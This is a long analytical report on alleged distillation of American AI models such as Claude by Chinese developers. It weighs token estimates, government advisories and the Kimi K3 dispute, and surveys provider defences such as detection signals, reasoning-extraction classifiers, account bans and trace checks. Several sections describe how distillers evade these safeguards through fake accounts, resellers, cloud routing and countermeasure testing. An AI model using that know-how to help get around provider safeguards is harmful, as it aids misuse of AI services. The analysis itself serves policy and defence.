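For comparison, the OpenThoughts set has about 10 billion tokens and Olmo 3's fine-tuning set about 20 billion. Estimates differ on the length of the 800,000 examples DeepSeek made with R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* put them at about 4 billion tokens, or 5,000 per example, while CNAS cites Epoch AI for 6.4 billion, or 8,000 per example. By either estimate, the text taken in the February campaigns was at least 23 times as large as those examples combined.

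CNAS goes further, saying that each company's share would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude". An equal split would give each company 8 to 33 times R1's set, but the real split was very unequal. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contain less text than R1 generated for its student models. This is why Lambert thought DeepSeek's use would have a negligible effect on its next model, while Moonshot's and MiniMax's could matter.

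Converting exchanges to tokens is much less reliable for the September figures. A programming agent sends a new request after every step, and the reply may be a single short command. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion tokens, not trillions. A developer also trains on fewer tokens than it receives, since much distillation is the routine data cleaning that Interconnects describes.

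Still, the September totals are a reason to revisit Lambert's February view that distillation was not a crucial factor. Alibaba's alleged total is more than nine times the combined total of the three February campaigns.

### The agencies' list and its dates

In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the strongest claim so far about distillation's importance. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (now Z.AI) of distilling American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of these companies' development and "not merely a supplement". They cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as support,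 but do not measure how much any model gained from distillation.

The agencies list the American models that each company allegedly used, and release dates provide a partial check. They say DeepSeek took data from twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

| Public release | Models the agencies list as DeepSeek's sources |
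|---|---|
| Before R1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| February to July 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, Grok 4 |
| August and September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Unclear | "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" |

Eight of the twelve models came out after R1, and three of those eight came out after the period in which DeepSeek supposedly used them. OpenAI has sold a GPT-4o mini and a GPT-4.1 nano, but no models with the exact names in the last row.

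The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and several updates of V3 that year, and it could have trained those on the outputs of most of the listed models. But the original R1, which caused the alarm about Chinese AI, could have learned only from the few older models on the list. These were poor teachers for a reasoning model, since GPT-4o did far worse than R1 on contest mathematics. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, would have been the obvious teacher, but it isn't on the list. So the list doesn't support the claim that distillation was the core of the original R1, though it doesn't rule out that DeepSeek used o1 or learned from ChatGPT text on the web.

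The claim about MiniMax has a similar problem with dates. The agencies say it improved its M2 model with data from Gemini 3 Pro, among others, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. A later version, M2.1, would fit. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and use, so training on its answers takes nothing from a closed model.

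The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek presented the figure as the cost of V3's final training run, so it also leaves out a great deal else, including staff and failed experiments. Distilled data would be a small part of the missing costs, since 6.4 billion tokens would cost $320,000 even at the $50 per million output tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra.

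The accusations about 2025 and 2026 may still be right. The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish, and their account of those years agrees with Anthropic's. But the list can't be relied on as a record of which model was distilled from which.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came within three points of Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index, barely five weeks after Fable's first release. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale. Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 had trained on Fable's answers (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*), and AI researchers disagreed about whether the timing made that possible. The three agencies repeated the accusation in September, saying that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for K3.

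Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied on X by mocking the dates. Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Xian joked that Moonshot must have "trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy of an existing model and credited Moonshot's own changes to the architecture and training method (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Huang said one of these changes makes 20 trillion tokens of training data as useful as 40 trillion. Moonshot says its structural changes make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, K2.

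Xian's joke leaves out the days in June before the government order took Fable off the market. Counting them, Fable had been on sale for a total of 17 days when K3 launched if Xian's launch date is right, or 19 if 李's date of 17 July is right. That is too short for pretraining, but Moonshot could have fine-tuned K3 on some of Fable's answers.

Anthropic's September figure for Moonshot averages 250,000 exchanges a day. If Moonshot moved half of them to Fable as soon as it went on sale, as MiniMax allegedly did with an earlier model, it would have collected roughly 2.4 million exchanges in 19 days. By Lambert's conversion, that is 24 to 59 billion tokens, more than Olmo 3's whole fine-tuning set. Nobody has shown that Moonshot did this. Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class, but its introduction doesn't name the company, and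 the case could have happened after K3's launch, since the report covers events up to August.

Moonshot may still have trained on Fable's outputs, but the dates limit how much this could have helped. Fine-tuning normally comes before the long reinforcement learning stage, so text that arrived in July would have had little time to be useful. Opus 4.8 is a more likely teacher because it had been on sale for longer. Panfilov and colleagues looked for its reasoning in K3, but their results were inconclusive.

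Huang's denial that K3 is a copy doesn't rule out distillation, because a company can invent a better architecture and also fine-tune the result on Claude's answers. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, attacked K3 because open-weight models reduce the profits from frontier research, but 李 reports that he also accepted that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

In the same post, Kratsios offered another explanation for K3's strength. He wrote that Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House*). The United States bars the sale of those chips to Chinese companies. If Kratsios is right, K3 owes some of its strength to American chips rather than to distillation. Lambert remarked in February that getting hold of a banned API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands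 of chips, so distillation is a practical way for a company short of chips to get more computing. A company with both the chips and API access would need distillation less, at least for this purpose.

Moonshot most likely used Claude's answers, mostly from Opus models, in K3's later training, but K3 probably owes more to its size, its pretraining and Moonshot's engineering. The first claim is based on Anthropic's logs and the second on how much 17 to 19 days of access to Fable could have contributed, so new evidence could change either.

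### Chinese documents and the Chinese government's position

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models has spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, November 2026). Companies have developed software to automate distillation, and specialist workers prepare the training material.

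In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and built 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on a programming problem.

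The researchers publicly named their teacher models, which suggests that they saw nothing to hide. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to train on a good answer from one expensive query as often as a team likes. These examples show that distillation is common, but not how much it contributed to K3 or DeepSeek V4, because they involve small datasets, older teachers and mostly small students. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

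In its policy documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation without telling companies to distill American models. In January, eight agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports distillation as a way to make AI cheaper to use in factories. A factory could, for example, distill a small model for inspecting welds from a Chinese model.

*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), another Global Times article, reports the Ministry of Commerce's response to the American agencies in September. The ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. It had said in July that many American companies distill Chinese models too. At private talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese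 officials were a little more flexible. An American official told Reuters that they defended distillation as standard but were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no firm commitment.

The ministry is right that the technique is common. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses it to improve its models. He complained that unauthorised distillation lets a competitor shorten its research and undercut the original on price. But the method's general legitimacy doesn't refute Anthropic's claims about fake accounts and 151 million exchanges.

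### The main cause or one of several

The American official who described the Chengdu talks said that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it is only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources were anonymous, and none gave a measurement of distillation's contribution.

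Part of the disagreement may be about how to divide credit between things that work only in combination. Suppose a developer's model would score as follows on some test (the numbers are invented):

| | Without bought answers | With bought answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak base model, little reinforcement learning | 20 | 25 |
| Strong base model, much reinforcement learning | 50 | 70 |

Together, the developer's own work and the bought answers add 50 points. The answers account for 5 of those points (10%) if they are counted first, and 20 (40%) if they are counted last. Both figures are valid. An American official who asks what would happen if the answers stopped tomorrow will arrive at the larger one, while a Chinese engineer who remembers building the base model will think of the smaller one. Distillation contributes less than half of the gain here by either measure, but with other numbers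 it could contribute more than half.

The comparison should also account for what the labs would have used instead. If DeepSeek or Moonshot had lost access to Claude, they could have trained on text from their own earlier models, other companies' open-weight models, or paid experts. The contribution of American answers is how much better they were than the next best source, and that gap shrinks as open-weight models improve. In February, Lambert thought Claude Opus 4.6 was unusually valuable for teaching long agent tasks, but he expected this advantage to fade within months, as had already happened in mathematics.

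CNAS infers that distillation must work well, because otherwise it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market to invest so much in it. Their investment shows that they think distillation is worth the price, but the price is low. The output tokens for MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cost roughly $1.3 million to $16 million at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Astra, and the agencies say Chinese companies paid less by sharing subscriptions. A company that spends tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would pay that for an improvement much too small to close a gap between countries.

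CNAS also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on "shortcuts". This is some evidence of what people in the industry believe, but a researcher who wants more original work has a reason to emphasise how much companies rely on them.

It is also unclear how much the gap has narrowed. On Epoch AI's index it did not narrow between 2023 and late 2025, although the agencies say distillation was already under way in late 2024. The more recent signs of catching up, from the UK's AI Security Institute and Mozilla, coincide with the largest alleged distillation campaigns, but also with much larger Chinese models and, if Kratsios is right, better chips.

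#### What evidence would separate the explanations

Outsiders cannot train the same Chinese model with and without American models' outputs to measure how much distillation helped. According to CNAS, they have neither the base model's training data nor the distilled text, and repeating a run at today's scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A result for one use of distillation would also not carry over to another. For example, a teacher model that grades 10,000-token solutions may differ greatly in value from one that grades 10-million-token solutions.

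Another possible clue is that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could explain this if science and programming skills are easier to copy, but developers may instead have focused their scarce computing on those skills because customers pay for them. CNAS therefore concludes that the pattern can't settle the question.

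The campaign figures allow a cruder test that CNAS does not try. If distillation were the main cause, the developers that took the most should, other things being equal, have caught up the most. But MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges Anthropic reported in February, and Alibaba for about three-quarters of those it reported in September, while the open-weight models that came closest to the frontier in the measurements of 2026 were mostly from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot. CAISI's tests put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May. By then, Anthropic had publicly attributed only 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, in its February report. The 12.1 million it reported later took place in July, too late to have helped V4 Pro.

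This is weak evidence against the view that distillation was the main cause of the catch-up, because the companies differ in many other ways. Anthropic's figures don't cover purchases from OpenAI and Google. Alibaba keeps the weights of some of its models private, and its alleged campaigns were recent enough that they may have benefited models it hadn't yet released. If Alibaba's next models improve much faster than those of developers with similar computing power and less access to Claude, the case for distillation as the main cause will look stronger.

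A sudden loss of access would be more informative. If a provider cut off one developer for several months and its models fell behind those of comparable developers in the skills it had been distilling, the gap would be a direct estimate of how much distillation had helped. Internal records would be better still. A developer's training recipe would show what share of its fine-tuning data came from Claude, and the small experiments that developers constantly run would show how much that data improved the model. CNAS recommends controlled experiments by outsiders, more study of what Chinese engineers write to one another, and research into the resale market. The experiments could measure how much distillation helps, while the other two would mainly show how common it is.

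On present evidence, the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development is too strong for R1 and unproven for later models. Lambert's view that it isn't crucial fits the published experiments better, but it predates the largest alleged campaigns. He also allowed that a laboratory with no training pipeline for a skill can gain a great deal by quickly buying examples of it from whoever is best. Distillation may therefore explain sudden progress in a particular area, such as programming agents, even if it explains little of the overall catch-up.

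### Second-hand distillation

A developer can benefit from an American model's answers without sending that model a prompt. CNAS points out that once one Chinese company has trained a model on Claude's answers and released the weights, others can train on that model's answers. DeepSeek's terms expressly allow others to train on R1's answers.

A developer can get complete reasoning traces and the probability of every token from an open-weight teacher, but not from a closed one. On-policy distillation needs those probabilities, so it becomes possible with an open-weight teacher. The student of the open-weight model therefore has a weaker teacher than the student of the closed model, but a better way of learning from it.

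Suppose a closed American model scores 80 on some test and two Chinese developers each have a model that scores 50. The first developer buys the closed model's answers, closes 40% of the gap to reach 62, and releases its weights. The second then distills the released model. It has only 12 points to gain, but with full traces and probabilities it might close 75% of that smaller gap and reach 59. The American company would have no record of the second developer's gain, which would come later because it depends on the first developer's release.

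The models distilled from R1, which were built on models from Alibaba and Meta, show how easily abilities can spread this way, regardless of where R1's skill came from.

American developers also learn from Chinese models. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 on answers from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and Microsoft AI used Qwen3 to choose training data. Alibaba reported in its own paper that some Qwen models learned from GPT-4o, so these American developers may have been learning indirectly from an American model. This supports the Commerce Ministry's point that developers everywhere learn from one another, though the Americans in these cases used models that Alibaba had released for free.

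Second-hand distillation makes it harder to tell how much of the catch-up came from distilling Claude directly. A Chinese model that writes like Claude may have learned from another Chinese model that was trained on Claude's answers, so the resemblance doesn't show which developer collected them. Comparing developers is also less informative, because those that took little from Claude may have gained from those that took a lot. If a provider cut off a single developer, the test would underestimate distillation's value, since that developer could still learn from its rivals' open-weight models.

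## How developers restrict access to stop rivals from distilling

A provider that wants to keep its answers out of a rival's training data can forbid distillation in its terms of service, refuse the rival an account, limit how much any customer buys, make the answers less useful for training, or stop selling the model. Measures later in this list generally keep more from the rival, but they also hurt honest customers more.

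### Permission

American developers allow some distillation of their models. In October 2024, OpenAI introduced a distillation tool that lets business customers make custom-trained versions of its models, as CNAS notes. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms generally forbid customers to use their models' answers to build a competing language model.

Lambert writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that the companies have largely left this rule unenforced. Before the Chinese cases, he knew of only one prominent instance of a provider restricting a company's accounts. Many of the customers who come close to breaking the rule are American. In a 2026 trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk replied that AI companies generally distill one another and, when pressed, answered "Partly". Lambert thinks most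 startups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely done some distillation too.

The rule is also hard to apply. Lambert gives the example of a developer who uses GPT to make training data for a small program that turns PDFs into clean text. The developer then converts many documents with the program and trains a new language model on them. It is unclear whether that model counts as distilled from GPT. A university laboratory that reads the terms strictly might give up the project, while a company that expects no consequences will carry on. Lambert thinks Chinese companies would probably continue even if the United States banned this use of APIs and added legal penalties.

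Terms of service still give a provider grounds for closing an account. In February 2026 Anthropic cited its terms and regional restrictions when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models.

### Entry

Anthropic bans sales of Claude in China and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security. OpenAI cut off its API in China in July 2024, according to coverage that CNAS cites. To enforce such bans, developers need to check who their customers are, such as by payment card, billing address and where requests come from.

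In February, Anthropic also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes fraudsters had used most often to open accounts. Legitimate customers in these groups may find it hardest to prove who they are, because a three-person startup has little paperwork and an independent security researcher may have no employer to vouch for them. The ownership rule also shuts out companies with no interest in training models, such as a Chinese retailer's Singapore branch that wants to use Claude to answer customers' emails.

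The regional bans also push ordinary Chinese programmers to the same unauthorised resellers that distillers use. The most popular seller of Claude access has recorded more than 50,000 transactions. This trade pays for the accounts that distillers use and helps hide their requests. If Anthropic sold openly in China, it would lose the legal and political benefits of the ban, but its ordinary Chinese customers' requests would no longer be mixed with the distillers'.

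The tighter checks did not keep determined companies out. The 25,000 fake accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba were active from April to June, after the February changes.

### Volume

The simplest way to limit volume is to cap each account's usage, but this does little against a campaign spread over many accounts. The accounts that Anthropic caught in February averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a programmer working with an AI agent might send in a few days. Developers therefore look for accounts that act together.

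CNAS sorts the evidence into four kinds of signal. Prompt signals come from what the customer asks for, such as thousands of requests to grade solutions. Identity signals include the payment method, email address and account age. Network signals show where a request comes from and whether that matches the registered address. Behavioural signals concern use over time, such as identical templates on many accounts or a sudden switch to a new model on the day it is released. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory of September 2026 adds behavioural examples, including new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and subscriptions that generate as much traffic as a large company would.

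Each signal is weak on its own because honest customers also produce it. A university lecturer may ask for 300 graded essays with reasons, and a travelling consultant may log in from a country that doesn't match their card. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the leading laboratories, lists the main distillation methods and likewise warns that each has benign uses.

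Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to a distiller, and that each kind of signal is ten times as common among distillers as among honest customers. If the signals are independent, the chance that a flagged account belongs to a distiller grows like this:

| Kinds of signal present | Chance that the account belongs to a distiller |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 50% |

The figures are invented, but they show why a provider that closes accounts on the basis of two signals would mostly be closing honest ones. They also show the value of linking accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request is not evidence of distillation, but an innocent explanation becomes very unlikely when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations aimed at the same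 narrow skill.

Toner told senators that many of the possible measures against distillation would probably also flag legitimate activity and hinder normal commercial use. Anthropic's figures for its newest safeguard are much better than those in the table, but they cover a narrower problem. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's October announcement, says that a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning wrongly stops fewer than 0.1% of requests. At a rate of 0.1%, a provider that handles 100 million honest requests a day would wrongly block 100,000 of them. Mistakes also make up a larger share of blocked requests as distillers give up, because the number of honest requests stays the same. The classifier only looks for attempts to get hidden reasoning. A distiller who asks ordinary programming questions and saves the answers looks much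 more like an ordinary customer, so a classifier aimed at that behavior would make more mistakes.

Once a provider has identified an account as distilling its model, it can limit the account, ban it or make it more expensive to use. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began. It also sets stricter limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since 24 September 2026, it has again charged for requests blocked by its more accurate safeguards, including honest customers' requests that are blocked by mistake.

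The charge itself won't deter a large company. If the laboratory that tried more than 12,000 extraction techniques on Claude had sent 10,000 tokens each time, it would have paid about $1,200 at Fable 5.1's list price for input. Fast bans probably matter more. Suppose a fraudulent account costs $20 to set up. At 670 exchanges per account, that adds 3 cents per exchange, or about $690,000 for the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot. If Anthropic closed accounts after a tenth as many exchanges, the extra cost would be nearly $7 million. CNAS found that one large reseller already lists a "ban cost" among its normal operating expenses.

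### Why each company sees only part of a campaign

A developer sees all four kinds of signal when a request comes through its own API, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon, Amazon handles the request, and it promises customers not to share their prompts or answers with the model's developer. Many companies choose a cloud service partly for that promise, since their prompts may contain medical records or details of unreleased products. Anthropic may therefore see little or nothing of a distillation campaign that runs through Amazon.

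Amazon itself could look for the distillation campaign, but CNAS points out that Amazon has less reason to than Anthropic does. Amazon's business doesn't depend on Claude staying ahead of other models, and it also offers open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. The security, safety and sales teams at a cloud company may each hold part of the evidence.

Routing services such as OpenRouter give programmers one connection to many companies' models and send each request to whichever offers the best price or performance. The company running the model may see only the routing service's credentials, not the customer's. OpenRouter has a setting that customers can turn on to restrict their requests to models whose developers permit distillation. Unauthorised resellers deliberately hide their customers.

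If someone sends a million requests to GPT-5.5 through each of OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, none of the three companies can tell that the campaign totals three million. If the requests also come through resellers, the identity, network and behavioural signals may all be unreliable. In the invented example above, with only one signal left, the chance that the account belongs to a distiller is 0.1%.

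Prompts are harder to hide, because the model has to receive a request to answer it. Prompt signals are therefore the most dependable kind, which helps explain why Anthropic has put so much work into classifiers that analyze requests.

### Sharing information

The obvious remedy is for companies to share what they see. In February, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and that partners who saw the same actors on their own platforms had helped it attribute some campaigns. CNAS reports that the Frontier Model Forum has begun helping its members share information about distillation. But xAI was not a member as of June 2026, and CNAS wants the Forum to let routing services such as OpenRouter take part as well.

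Legal concerns have slowed information sharing between developers. Toner heard in private conversations that company lawyers advise limiting it in case competition authorities object to rivals cooperating. CNAS adds that a privacy law restricting what providers may disclose about customers also causes uncertainty. Both Toner and CNAS want the Justice Department to publish guidance.

CNAS suggests that AI companies share suspicious signals through a database of hashes, which are short codes computed from the original data. Technology companies already use this method against terrorist content. If OpenAI and Google both submitted the same hash, they would know they had seen the same signal, without either showing the other a customer's prompt.

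In April, the White House promised to share what it knew with American AI companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI then recommended that the companies detect and block suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour, and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. It also recommended comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and the services that combine several APIs, to reveal campaigns spread over many providers.

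Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, wrote in mid-October that the executive branch had issued no comprehensive new policy on distillation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had suggested that AI developers' own defences might reduce the need for government action on open models.

### Quality

A provider can also sell rivals answers that are less useful as training data. Some changes apply to every customer, such as hiding reasoning traces, which the leading closed models do. In October, Anthropic published an estimate of how much this hinders distillation. 许 reports that a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full traces scored 80.4% on the bug-fixing test SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, failing about 44% more tasks.

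This penalty is larger than the one Javaheri and colleagues found in mathematics, where small students trained on summaries caught up after reinforcement learning. Full traces may matter more in programming or to a stronger student, or the penalty may be larger only because Anthropic's students had no reinforcement learning afterwards. Still, a student scored 71.8% without the hidden reasoning, close to the 74% that the American government measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same test. Telling how much the summaries added would require the student's score before distillation.

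Another measure protects the encrypted copies of the traces. According to Anthropic's help page for programmers, *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks whether a trace comes back with the conversation that produced it, and returns an error if someone has changed the earlier messages. Anthropic first applied the check to API accounts opened from 31 August 2026, where it saw the most abuse, and extended it to every API account when it released Claude Fable 5.2. On its newest models, only the account that produced a trace, or a linked one, can use it, so a harvested transcript is less useful after Anthropic bans the account that collected it.

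Honest programmers also change earlier messages. Each turn of a long conversation costs more than the last, so many programs replace the oldest messages with a summary. These programs may now stop working until someone rewrites them. Developers can instead tell the API to drop the affected traces, but Claude then has to continue without its earlier reasoning, and Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the number of output tokens customers pay for. Anthropic has added its own tool for summarising old messages. Customers also benefit somewhat, since a leaked transcript no longer exposes the private information in its traces.

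Other changes apply only to suspects, such as the real-time defences that Google described in February and the secret alterations that the agencies recommend in their advisory. The alterations are secret because a distiller who noticed them would open another account. But according to the advisory, Chinese companies already test the quality of the answers they buy for signs of such countermeasures. Alterations too small for them to notice may do little harm to the student model, while large ones may seriously harm an honest customer whom the provider wrongly suspects. For example, a hospital whose software receives an error message can complain or switch to another model, but it might act on answers that are slightly wrong.

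Anthropic quickly backed away from its plan to secretly weaken some of Fable 5's answers, which is a reason to prefer open refusals. With most of the company's newer measures, customers can see what has happened from an error, a notice that the API has dropped a trace, or a charge on the bill.

### Withdrawing the API

The surest way for a developer to keep a model's answers from distillers is to stop selling access to the model. Anthropic partly did this in April 2026, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to approved partners, though mainly because of the model's hacking ability. No leading American developer has closed its general API to stop distillation.

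In *The distillation panic*, Lambert says that he wants American companies to be able to sell access without leaking their intellectual property, and asks them to explain why securing their APIs is so hard. He does not say that closing an open API to distillers is impossible, but some of his other points suggest that closing it completely is. He expects Chinese companies to ignore a ban, and he noted in Interconnects in February that many different APIs can do the routine processing. A simpler reason is that customers must be able to read an answer for it to be worth buying, and a developer can train on any text a customer can read. A provider can protect the reasoning behind an answer, but it can only make the answer itself slower and more expensive to collect.

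Distillers can also buy other people's conversations with American models, which Martindale (2026) describes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* as harder to stop than direct querying. The people in those conversations may be ordinary customers who have passed every check, so nothing in their requests reveals the distiller. These conversations are less useful than answers to prompts the distiller has chosen, but a large enough collection of programming sessions would still contain many good examples.

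Withdrawing the API would cost the provider far more than the other measures. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue just by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. At Fable 5.1's list prices, each trillion tokens would bring in between $10 million and $50 million, depending on the share that are output tokens. Withdrawal would also lose all the honest customers, whose payments help fund the next model, and would hurt the many businesses among them that have built products on the API.

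Toner advised Congress against measures aimed only at distillation if they restrict how American companies can offer their products. She is unsure how feasible it is to defend against distillation, and she worries that focusing narrowly on it would take staff and money from work on other threats, such as Chinese use of American models for cyberattacks. A provider could compromise by selling finished products, such as a programming assistant, without offering an API, but a distiller could still save what the assistant writes.

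### Whether the restrictions have slowed anyone

The measures Anthropic described in February did not stop the campaigns. The total it reported in September was about twelve times February's. Better detection may account for some of the increase, since Anthropic can count only what it finds. But DeepSeek's alleged traffic grew too much for better detection to be the main reason, unless Anthropic had missed almost everything before.

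Distillers also adapt quickly. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model in only a day, so if a developer adds a safeguard a month after releasing a model, distillers could train on its outputs for most of that month. This is a good reason to add safeguards at launch, as Anthropic did with preserved thinking on Fable 5.2.

The October measures appear to have worked much better. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that distillers are harvesting around 90 to 99% less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives a more exact version of the claim, quoting Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The figure therefore concerns hidden reasoning, and extraction of visible answers may have fallen by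 much less. It also can't include extraction that Anthropic has failed to detect, which is most likely when distillers use a new technique.

The difference between 90% and 99% is important. If the campaigns Anthropic reported in September shrank by those amounts, the remaining text, by Lambert's conversion from exchanges to tokens, would be:

| Accused developer | Reported in September (billions of tokens) | After a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
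|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek, 14 days | 121–303 | 12–30 | 1.2–3.0 |
| Moonshot, May to July | 230–575 | 23–58 | 2.3–5.8 |
| Alibaba | 1,510–3,775 | 151–378 | 15–38 |

After a 90% cut, Moonshot would still collect more in three months than the 20 billion tokens in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, but after a 99% cut it would collect much less. The text Alibaba could still collect would be useful in either case, although its exchanges may have been much shorter than Lambert assumed. The table also applies the cuts equally to all of the text, which overstates the effect if the safeguards mainly protect reasoning.

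The best evidence that restrictions have slowed a rival is a Reuters report of 26 November, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so. One of them said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards had slowed the company's work too, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

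These accounts fit the timing of Anthropic's measures, and the sources seem to know the companies. But the sources are anonymous, and only one of them blamed the safeguards for Zhipu's delay. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model Zhipu released instead, and a company making such a jump might well miss its release date anyway. Neither source said how much of the delay came from losing access to answers from American models.

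Outsiders will find later delays even harder to attribute, because restrictions on distillation now overlap with restrictions on chips. Since 19 November an American rule has required licences for data centres abroad to give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. One of the sources said this could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely, but that estimate concerns chips, not distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats the two kinds of restriction together.

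Moonshot's response also shows the limits of what one provider can do. Constantin reports that Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI and Anthropic have made theirs harder to copy. Anthropic had warned in October that this would happen unless other developers and cloud platforms adopted similar defences. The switch is still a setback for Moonshot if the new models are weaker in the skills it wants, such as long programming tasks, but the person familiar with Moonshot called Google's and Meta's latest releases attractive substitutes.

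In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Lambert's *The distillation panic* relays Kevin Xu's view that cutting off access could backfire. If Chinese companies depend on distillation to get close to the frontier, they may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. Cutting them off would give American companies a short-term advantage, but it would also give the Chinese companies a reason to learn those techniques.

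GLM-5.4, Zhipu's substitute for the delayed flagship, is an early hint of how that could turn out. It builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Zhipu says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that claim.

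## Whether distillation is theft in law

An American developer that catches a rival distilling its model can close the rival's accounts, but it might struggle to win in court. Sarah Tishler, a trade secrets lawyer, told the New York Times in June 2026 that it was not clear whether distillation is illegal, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis*. No American law forbids copying a model's capabilities as such, so the developer would have to prove copyright infringement, patent infringement, trade secret theft, breach of contract or unauthorised access to a computer. Most of these claims fit the theft of a weights file better than they fit distillation.

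### Copyright and patents

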